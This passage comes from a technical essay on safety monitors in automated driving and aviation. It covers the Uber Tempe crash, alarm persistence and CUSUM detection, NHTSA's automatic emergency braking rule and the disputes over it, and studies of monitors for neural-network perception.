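| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | Barred | 5 | 39 mph (recorded) |
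| 1 second | Allowed | 20 | About 39 mph |
| None | Barred | 5 | Close to 39 mph |
| None | Allowed | 5 | About 30 mph |
| None | Allowed | 20 | About 22 mph |

Removing only the wait would have changed little, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. Allowing hard braking after the wait would not have helped much either, since only 0.2 seconds remained before impact. With both restrictions removed and the faster build-up, the car would have hit Herzberg with less than a third of the energy.

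### Requiring an alarm to persist

Waiting to see whether an alarm persists is a common way to reduce false alarms. In the simplest form, the monitor intervenes only after k consecutive sensor frames indicate danger. If each frame in a safe situation has probability α of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability that k frames in a row are wrong is α^k. The rule adds k − 1 frames of delay.

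Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second with α = 1%, in a car travelling at 43.2 miles per hour. The last column instead covers the case where one false detection in a hundred has a lasting cause, such as a reflection, and continues for more than a second.

| Frames required, k | Added delay | Distance travelled | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, some lasting errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
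| 1 | None | None | 360 an hour | 360 an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.9 m | 4 an hour | 7 an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 3.9 m | 1 in 28 hours | 4 an hour |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 7.7 m | 1 in 280,000 hours | 4 an hour |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 19.3 m | Practically none | 4 an hour |

If errors are independent, waiting a few tenths of a second removes nearly all false alarms. If some errors persist, the first 0.2 seconds remove most of the false alarms that waiting can remove, and the car travels another 15 metres during the remaining 0.8 seconds for almost no benefit. A full second is therefore hard to justify without knowing how long false detections usually last.

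False alarms in hospitals can take many seconds to clear. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a study of 316,688 alarms in trauma care, in which a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms and a 5-second delay 49%. In an intensive care unit, delays of 14 and 19 seconds cut alarms by 50% and 67%. Such delays may be acceptable when a patient's oxygen level dips briefly, but a car at 43 miles per hour travels nearly 100 metres in five seconds.

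Persistence rules also delay real alarms by more than k − 1 frames if the sensor sometimes misses the hazard. If each frame has a 90% chance of detecting a real danger, the chance of 11 detections in the first 11 frames is only 31%. Each missed frame restarts the count, so the average delay is about 2.1 seconds instead of one. A rule that requires, for example, 8 detections out of 11 is less sensitive to missed frames. Uber's software did not count frames, but its path prediction had a similar weakness because every new classification discarded the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road.

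A delayed alarm is a missed detection if it comes too late to help. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), which studies event detection by radio sensing, counts an event as missed if no alarm comes before a deadline. A car travelling at 43 miles per hour that can brake at 0.71 g must start braking 1.4 seconds before it would hit an obstacle to stop in time. If the car always waits one second before braking, the monitor must detect the hazard at least 2.4 seconds ahead, and detections between 2.4 and 1.4 seconds ahead, which would otherwise have been in time, become misses.

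A better rule takes account of how strong each piece of evidence is. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the logarithm of each frame's likelihood ratio, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. A few very convincing frames can therefore trigger it quickly. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) gives log γ as a suitable threshold, where γ is the required average number of frames between false alarms. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), the delay is then about

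log γ / I

frames, where I is the average information each frame gives about the danger. For very large γ, no rule with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case average delay.

I is 4.5 for the bell curves in the first section, whose centres are three standard deviations apart. At ten frames a second, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 hours gives a delay of about four frames, or 0.4 seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only half a frame, but doubling the noise quadruples the delay to about 1.5 seconds. Better sensors or classification can save far more time than tolerating a few more false alarms.

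A short average delay is not enough for a braking system, because a few very late alarms can kill people even if most are early. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) instead limits the probability that the delay exceeds a stated value, as well as the probability of a false alarm. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which concerns alarms in business processes, recommends choosing the number of consecutive warnings and the alarm threshold together. A designer can then compare a short wait with a high threshold to a longer wait with a lower one.

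### How Uber had assessed the risk

The NTSB wrote that a momentary suppression of braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms are normal in a system under development. But it objected that Uber had combined the suppression with a ban on braking hard just to lessen an impact, had disabled Volvo's system, and had left one operator to make up for all of this. Until autumn 2017, each car had carried two operators.

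Uber should have expected both the pedestrian and the inattentive operator. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely reviewed the camera footage. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails. Suppressing false alarms may therefore have made operators less attentive because the car seemed more reliable, even as their attention became more important.

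The Uber division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It did have a technical system-safety team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. After the crash, an internal review recommended an independent automatic braking system and risk management in every phase of operations.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had shortened the one-second suppression of braking to test the effect, and then removed it. The new software braked hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of an impact, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second operator back in each car, and installed cameras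 that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the one-second wait had been unnecessary at 45 miles per hour, because the cars were now much slower and Uber had changed the perception software at the same time.

### How much of the crash the wait explains

The software took 4.4 seconds from first detecting Herzberg to recognising an emergency, more than four times as long as the one-second suppression of braking. The car was about 107 metres away at first detection, and braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. When Uber replayed the crash with its September 2018 software, the car classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough that the emergency rules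 would have made little difference.

Volvo's system would probably have helped even though it would have braked late. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, this slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

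The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

One crash also cannot show whether a one-second wait prevents more harm than it causes. Unneeded hard braking can cause rear-end collisions. Other drivers rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, though the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. To choose the length of the wait, Uber needed to know how often the software falsely detected an emergency, how long those errors lasted, and how often operators failed to respond to real emergencies. The NTSB's account of the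 design gives none of these figures.

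## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Most new cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), a monitor that scans the road ahead with radar, cameras or both. Uber had switched off Volvo's version before the Tempe crash. AEB warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. The driver is the primary controller, and hard braking is the backup action.

In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory in new cars and light trucks through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. NHTSA limits errors through track tests, whereas aviation regulators set a probability limit for each kind of error. A car must avoid contact in one set of staged situations and must not brake hard in two others. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*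 (2024) estimates that each year the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries.

### The collisions a car must avoid

The rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), gives a range of speeds for each test, and NHTSA may pick any speed within it.

| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
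| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12 to 40 metres ahead brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | Both cars at 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult walks across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walks out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
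| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The tests use mannequins as pedestrians, and a robot presses the brake pedal in tests that require driver braking. AEB must also brake for vehicles at up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, but the rule has no performance test for those higher speeds.

The rule requires the monitor to withstand very little sensor noise. Its tests take place on a dry track in clear weather, the car never drives towards a low sun, and there are no bridges or signs overhead.

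The new rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) sets no limit on latency, but its requirement to avoid contact implies one. If a car can brake at 0.9 g, it needs 28 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so it must start braking at least 1.26 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. From 40 km/h, it needs 7 metres and can wait until 0.63 seconds before. Tests under the carmakers' voluntary agreement of 2016 went no faster than 40 km/h, so the new rule doubles how many seconds ahead the monitor must recognise a collision.

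### No contact and no second chances

In NHTSA's consumer ratings, a car had passed if it met the performance requirement in five of seven test runs. Many carmakers and suppliers wanted the new rule to use the same standard, or to let cars touch the test target at low speed. NHTSA refused both requests, arguing that a mature system should succeed every time in ideal conditions and that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed.

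Under the five-out-of-seven rule, a car that hits the target in 20% of runs would pass 85% of the time. It would complete all seven runs without contact only 21% of the time. Even so, a few runs without contact are weak evidence of a low failure rate. NHTSA typically ran each pedestrian test five times in its research, and five runs without contact only rule out a failure rate above 45% with 95% confidence.

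Much of the pressure on carmakers to do better comes from their fear of failing a test. NHTSA has set no maximum number of test runs. A carmaker that wants a 95% chance of passing all 20 runs of its hardest test needs a car that fails fewer than about one run in 400. NHTSA lets each carmaker choose its own margin, so the missed-detection rate depends partly on how much legal risk the carmaker will accept.

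When NHTSA wrote the rule, few cars could meet it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had rated pedestrian braking in 194 models from 2023. Only 33 avoided the mannequin in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so at night. NHTSA tested six 2023 models using its own procedures. The best one hit a target only in the hardest test with a braking car ahead, where it made contact in three of five runs at about 5 km/h or less. The agency said that makers had designed these cars for easier tests, and that the law allows it to require better technology than most cars have.

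### Two tests for unwanted braking

NHTSA runs two false-activation tests at 80 km/h, each with and without the driver braking. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across trenches. In the second, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart, as if they were in the lanes on either side. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

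Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, wanted a limit of zero because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it may confuse the driver. NHTSA answered that light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and engine drag, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

Several carmakers and suppliers wanted NHTSA to drop the tests. They argued that two scenes are weak evidence of how a car behaves on real roads, that current sensors rarely make these mistakes, and that a carmaker could program a car to pass. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive". It kept them because trench plates and parked cars are common and had caused trouble for earlier sensors, and because it wanted to stop old faults from returning in new designs.

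That good reason for keeping two cheap tests would also justify adding more. The equivalent United Nations regulation includes scenarios with bends and turns. NHTSA called these relevant but left them out, saying that no regulation can test everything. Honda had warned about such a case, in which the road curves left and a car parked on the right is straight ahead until the driver turns.

### The alternatives NHTSA rejected

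NHTSA had also considered requiring carmakers to keep records instead of requiring tests. The records would have shown that a carmaker followed industry standards for safe design, such as ISO 26262, to prevent false braking. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this idea because engineers deal with most false alarms during development. The carmaker FCA objected that a safety standard should apply to the finished car, not to how the company built it. NHTSA largely agreed with FCA, though it considered such records useful and said it could still demand them in an investigation.

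The other alternative NHTSA considered was to make cars record what happened whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB and IIHS supported this. Bosch, which makes AEB systems, replied that a recorder cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen added that investigators would usually need camera images, which most cars have no room to store. NHTSA dropped the idea but may return to it when it revises its general rules for crash recorders.

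Of these options, only recording could have measured a false-alarm rate. Even a count of activations, without images, would have set an upper limit on the number of false ones. However, the proposed threshold for triggering a recording was too high for this purpose. A car that brakes at 0.5 g for a full second slows by less than 18 km/h, so many frightening false alarms would have gone unrecorded.

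### How little a clean run shows

Each false-activation run starts five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the parked cars, which at 80 km/h is 111 metres away. By the rule of three, showing that a car brakes falsely less than once per million kilometres requires 3 million kilometres without a false alarm. That would take 27 million runs, which would test only these two scenes.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a rate of this size matters. Americans drive about 5 trillion kilometres a year. If cars built to meet the rule braked falsely one extra time per million kilometres compared with today's cars, there would be 5 million extra false alarms a year, or about 200 for each injury that NHTSA expects the rule to prevent or lessen. If more than one in 200 of these false alarms injured someone, the rule would add injuries overall. At one extra false alarm per 10 million kilometres, that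 threshold would be one in 20.

Most false alarms probably harm nobody, because there is often no car close behind. But NHTSA states in its economic analysis that there are too few data to estimate how often false braking happens or what happens as a result.

### The carmakers' petition

After NHTSA published the rule, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, petitioned the agency to reconsider it. They argued that a car can avoid all contact at high speed only by braking earlier, on weaker evidence. Toyota pointed out that better software can account for bends and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course to avoid a collision themselves. In the Alliance's simulation of one version of the hidden-child test, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond. A driver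 behind could not react that fast, so a false alarm of this kind could cause a rear-end crash.

In its reply that November, NHTSA (2024) called these fears largely speculative because the petitioners had supplied no data on how many extra false alarms to expect. Its analysis had assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same as in today's cars. The agency added that the rule's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so the benefits would probably still exceed the costs even if that assumption were wrong.

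False alarms would have to cancel about 94% of the rule's benefits before its costs exceeded what remained. That is a convincing reason to have a rule, but a much weaker reason to choose this one over a slightly more lenient one. Toyota and Volkswagen had asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. For pedestrians, NHTSA calculated that this would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death, a loss worth $179 million, or 4.9% of the pedestrian benefits. A modest rise in false alarms could cost as much.

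Allowing gentle contact would probably not reduce false alarms much, though. The table assumes a stationary target and immediate braking at 0.9 g.

| Speed | Latest braking, no contact | Latest braking, contact at 10 km/h | Impact speed if braking starts 0.15 s too late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 km/h | 0.63 s before impact | 0.59 s | 20 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 0.94 s | 0.92 s | 24 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.26 s | 1.24 s | 28 km/h |

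The concession would give the monitor between 0.02 and 0.04 seconds more before it had to brake. It would also do little to accommodate the variation the Alliance complained about. In NHTSA's own research, the time when AEB began braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds, and a car that started braking 0.15 seconds too late would hit the target at well over 10 km/h. NHTSA's refusal therefore seems right, although the agency did not make this argument.

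The top speed at which a car must avoid all contact in the tests affects how long it can wait before braking. MEMA, a suppliers' group, proposed requiring no contact up to about 40 km/h and only a reduction in speed above that. If a car travelling at 80 km/h only had to slow to 40 km/h before impact, it could wait 0.3 seconds longer to brake. At ten sensor frames a second, that gives it three more frames, which would remove most momentary errors. However, it would also allow impacts at 40 km/h that a stricter rule might have prevented.

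### Recalls as the limit on false alarms

NHTSA deals with false alarms mainly through its power to order recalls. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, called this unfair because carmakers would face recalls for a side effect of meeting the rule. NHTSA replied that false alarms arise in too many ways for a fixed test to cover, and that investigators can judge each case individually. It also said that false braking is an engineering failure, since nothing in the rule requires it.

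The rule pushes makers towards false alarms if they meet it only by lowering the threshold for braking, rather than with better sensors and software. NHTSA cites rapid progress as evidence that the technology is improving. In an IIHS test in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The test counts only collisions, so it doesn't show whether the newer cars also brake more often when there is no hazard.

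The collision tests do not penalise early braking. In its 2024 revision, NHTSA removed the word "imminent" from the test requirement for cars approaching another vehicle, to make clear that the test sets no requirement for when AEB activates. A car that braked far too early would still pass. Only the false-activation tests, which use a steel plate and two parked cars, and the threat of a recall discourage makers from building such a car.

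A recall also comes after the harm and sets no target rate for designers. An engineer choosing a threshold today knows that any contact on the test track is a failure, but has to guess how many complaints about false braking would lead to an investigation.

### Evidence from the road

The evidence that AEB prevents crashes is good. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% and that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. These figures come from ordinary driving with earlier systems, so they reflect the effects of rain, dirty sensors and drivers who ignore warnings. They do not show how many more crashes a system built for the new tests would prevent.

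There is much less evidence on false alarms. Makers have recalled cars because AEB could brake unexpectedly and cause a rear-end crash, and NHTSA has opened several investigations into the same problem. The agency treats these cases as proof that the recall system works. They also show that false braking has been a real defect in cars on the road, but recalls and complaints do not give a rate per kilometre. Drivers have little reason to report a brief jolt, and the number of complaints depends on how many cars a maker has sold. To find the net effect, researchers would need to count how often cars with AEB are hit from behind as well as how often they hit others.

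Drivers irritated by false alarms are less able than F-16 pilots to turn the system off. The rule forbids makers to fit an off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles, and the system must normally come back on each time the car starts. It may switch itself off in a few situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode. A false alarm is therefore less likely to lead to a missed detection later, which removes the strongest reason the F-16's designers had for making false alarms their first concern. The remaining reason to limit false alarms is the danger to people in the car behind, who did not choose the system and may not have it themselves.

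### The proposed delay to 2031

In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation took the carmakers' dispute with NHTSA to a federal appeals court, asking it to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2025). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

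On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

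The problems with 2025 models are consistent with the jump in the IIHS results, because the IIHS test stopped at 70 km/h, while the rule goes up to 80 km/h for AEB alone and 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. But the problems weaken NHTSA's earlier argument that manufacturers were already close to meeting the whole rule.

NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Two years earlier, it rejected the carmakers' petition partly because nobody had such data. The carmakers are in the best position to supply the data, at least for cars that send driving records to them. They also have a stake in the results, so NHTSA would need to see how they decided which activations were false.

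Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the rule. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and safety organisations, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that carmakers originally had more than five years to comply. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to bring in self-driving cars sooner, since they also depend on automatic braking.

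Many of the systems counted in the 90% figure would fail the new tests, so the figure is not evidence that makers can meet the deadline. But by NHTSA's estimate, the delay would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over the time that two model years of noncompliant cars are on the road. The number would be smaller if makers improve their systems anyway, or if systems rushed out by 2029 would have caused crashes by braking unnecessarily.

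### Simple, sensitive and tolerant

Emergency braking also illustrates a more general argument that a monitor that must interpret its surroundings cannot be simple enough to verify, sensitive to real danger, and tolerant of harmless situations all at once.

A monitor that brakes whenever its radar detects anything ahead would miss little, and engineers could verify it completely, but it would also brake for steel trench plates, overhead signs and parked cars outside its path. Programming it to ignore stationary objects would remove most of those false alarms and keep the program simple, but the car would then drive into stopped traffic. A monitor that used cameras and a neural network could distinguish a steel plate from a stopped car, but it would be about as hard to verify as the driving software it is supposed to check.

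When Honda raised the example of the bend, NHTSA answered that a well-equipped car can detect the shape of the road ahead. This third option is reasonable in an ordinary car, where AEB backs up a driver who usually brakes in time. It is less satisfactory for a self-driving car if the argument for the car's safety depends on a monitor that engineers can verify.

The argument applies to current sensors and is not a mathematical law. The F-16's monitor comes close to having all three properties because it works from a stored map and direct measurements of position and speed. A road sensor that accurately measured the height of objects would let a simple program ignore plates and signs, but the program still could not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

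In 2021, Daniel Jackson's group at MIT proposed certified control, in which the primary controller interprets the sensor data and justifies each action with evidence that a simple monitor can check. For example, a self-driving car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including half a second of latency. Its controller could select lidar points that lie on the road surface and cover the lane for those 40 metres. The monitor would check that the points came from the sensor, that they lie flat, and that no gap between them could hide a person. If the check failed, the monitor would brake. In snow, the controller could leave out reflections from snowflakes, so the monitor would not need to recognise snow.

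It would then be hard for an unsafe action from a faulty controller to pass the monitor, because the controller would have to provide convincing evidence that a blocked road was clear. False alarms would still happen whenever the road was clear but the controller could not provide evidence of this, perhaps because a wet surface reflected too little light. Engineers could reduce these false alarms by improving the controller, without verifying the monitor again. The method does not transfer easily to ordinary AEB, since a human driver cannot provide lidar points.

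Even if the lane is proven clear, someone may enter it before the car passes. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was only partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact. To protect someone in her position, the monitor's designers would have to assume a maximum speed at which people may enter the lane, as designers of factory safeguards do. The monitor would then brake for many pedestrians who were only waiting at the kerb.

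## Monitors of machine-learned perception

Many newer monitors depend on neural networks that find pedestrians, vehicles or signs in camera images. Sometimes the network is part of the monitor, and sometimes a separate monitor checks for the network's mistakes. In both cases, the network's error rate depends on the scenes it processes, so designers cannot calculate it from a formula. They have to set a limit on the error rate, then test the network on enough scenes to find out whether it stays within that limit.

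### From a runway hazard to a limit per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this derivation for an aircraft on the ground. No Entry signs mark areas of an airport that aircraft must stay out of. A neural network detects these signs in images from an onboard camera, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The pilot is the primary controller, and the network is part of the monitor. The full system could also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

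He starts from a failure of the whole system and works down a fault tree, allocating the risk from the top as designers of satellite navigation do:

1. The failure is a malfunction of the alert. Pilots are still expected to look for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment grades it as minor and allows it once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. The cause may be the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, a hardware fault or the sign detector.
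3. The assessment allows the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, a tenth of what the hourly limit permits over an assumed four-hour flight. With an average of two signs per flight, it may fail on one sign in 5,000.
4. The sign detector can fail by not confirming a real sign or by confirming one that isn't there.

The network must find the sign from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves the detector about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The system uses 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six.

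If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and these errors are independent, the system fails when seven or more images miss it:

β = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Setting β to one in 5,000 gives p = 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which reduces β to about one in 20,000. A network that misses the sign in 10% of images could therefore be good enough.

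Pai includes false confirmation in the fault tree but derives no limit for it. He assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and leaves false detections to later work. The same method can supply a limit. Suppose the aircraft taxis for ten minutes, long enough to collect about 500 separate sets of 12 images, and the system is allowed to confirm a nonexistent sign on one taxi in 5,000. The probability of a false confirmation from each set must then be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

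| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Highest permitted false-detection rate per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 12% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 8% | 4.8% |

Requiring more detections tightens the limit on misses and loosens the limit on false detections. When six detections out of 12 are required, the network's allowed miss rate is more than four times its allowed false-detection rate, because the aircraft spends most of its time where there is no sign.

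These limits hold only if errors are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Twelve images taken within about a second show nearly the same scene. Suppose the network misses one sign in 100 in all 12 images, perhaps because of glare, and misses the other signs in 9% of their images. The network still meets the 10% limit, but the system fails on at least one sign in 100, 50 times the permitted rate.

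Pai answers that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. That works if they test the limit for whole signs as well as for single images. By the rule of three, testing the limit for whole signs would require about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failed confirmation.

### Equal error rates, unequal safety

Pai treats every missed sign as equally serious. For a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian in the road is far worse than missing one on the pavement. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take such differences into account. They give each outcome a safety score, S, and a mission score, M, which measures how well the system does its job. The measures are averages over the situations the system meets:

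- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it;
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor;
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

In principle, the scores cover all the consequences of a prediction until the end of the journey. Nobody can compute that for a real road, so engineers approximate the scores using labelled images. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard from the network's errors. Safety gain can be negative if unneeded interventions do more harm than the needed ones prevent.

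Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and misses a pedestrian in 20 of them, ten in the road and ten on the pavement. Each miss that the monitor doesn't catch lowers the safety score by 1 point if the pedestrian is in the road and by 0.1 if the pedestrian is on the pavement. Each false alarm lowers the mission score by 1 point.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses caught in the road | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
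| Misses caught on the pavement | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 30 of 980 | 30 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Safety gain per 1,000 images | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Residual hazard per 1,000 images | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Availability cost per 1,000 images | 30 | 30 |

The monitors have the same accuracy, α (3.1%) and β (40%), but monitor A removes more than twice as much hazard. The result depends on the weights, which someone has to justify. Guerin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the usual error rates also rest on a safety assumption, that all errors are equally bad.

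*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses the three measures to compare monitors for a network that detects objects in road images. The paper's own monitor learns readable rules about when the network is unreliable, based on weather, time of day and image quality. In one test, an error counted as hazardous only if the network missed a stopped car ahead.

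| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can protect the system without making it much less available. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would have achieved the same safety gain without reducing availability. They argue that little hazard was left to remove because they had already excluded the conditions in which the network was unreliable. If so, the safety gain in this test came entirely from that exclusion. The neural-network monitor removed about 85% of the hazard but also needlessly rejected 77% of the images.

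The differences in safety gain are also uncertain, because the rates correspond to only about a dozen hazardous images in a test set of roughly 2,300. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, since all of them monitored the same network, but the total is 0.0038 for one and 0.0057 for another.

### The FAME experiment

A monitor can also check a network's output against a fixed rule. Yang and Wang (2025) present one such method, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), in *Taming Silent Failures*. Engineers write a safety requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turns the requirement into a small monitoring program. In their experiment, a network had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor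 time as the network it watched.

Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so they calculate with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run.

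The paper gives no such range for the detection rate, but the same method puts it between 79% and 99%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. A monitor that caught only 79% of failures would still catch at least 29 out of 31 about one time in 40. Showing that the miss rate was below 1% would take about 300 failures with none missed, which would require nearly 1,000 difficult runs.

Even with the false-alarm rate bounded at 3.6% of runs, the monitor could raise about two false alarms an hour if each run lasted one minute. The bound also comes entirely from the ordinary runs, whereas a monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm in fog or glare, when the network's confidence fluctuates but the pedestrian is in no danger.

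In both missed failures, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule applied only to objects that the network labelled as pedestrians, so it did not apply in either case. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has the true identity of each object. A car on the road would need another source of information, such as a thermal camera, to detect that the object was a person.

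The experiment also defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks. The 93.5% therefore measures how well the monitor detects these violations, not how many collisions it would prevent.

### Why a miss rate depends on the primary controller

A missed-detection rate is an average over the dangerous situations that the primary controller creates, so it can change when engineers improve the controller without changing the monitor. Suppose a controller gets into 100 dangerous situations and the monitor can resolve 80 of them. Further training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The monitor now resolves 20 out of 40, so its coverage, 1 − β, has fallen from 80% to 50%. There are still 20 crashes, so the training has made the monitored car no safer. If the training also introduces five new situations that the monitor can't resolve, the controller gets into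 45 dangerous situations instead of 100, but the car crashes 25 times instead of 20.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive and tested each on 2,400 trips. Unlike the network, the monitor used lidar. It braked when an obstacle ahead was too close for the car's speed.

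They first recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
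| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer than the second when each drove alone, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the second in all four kinds of traffic. The largest increase was 18%, in traffic with twice as many vehicles as normal. In normal traffic the increase was 4%, which could easily be chance. The monitor was still worth having, since it prevented more than half of the crashes with every version. The fifth version with the monitor was also safer than the first.

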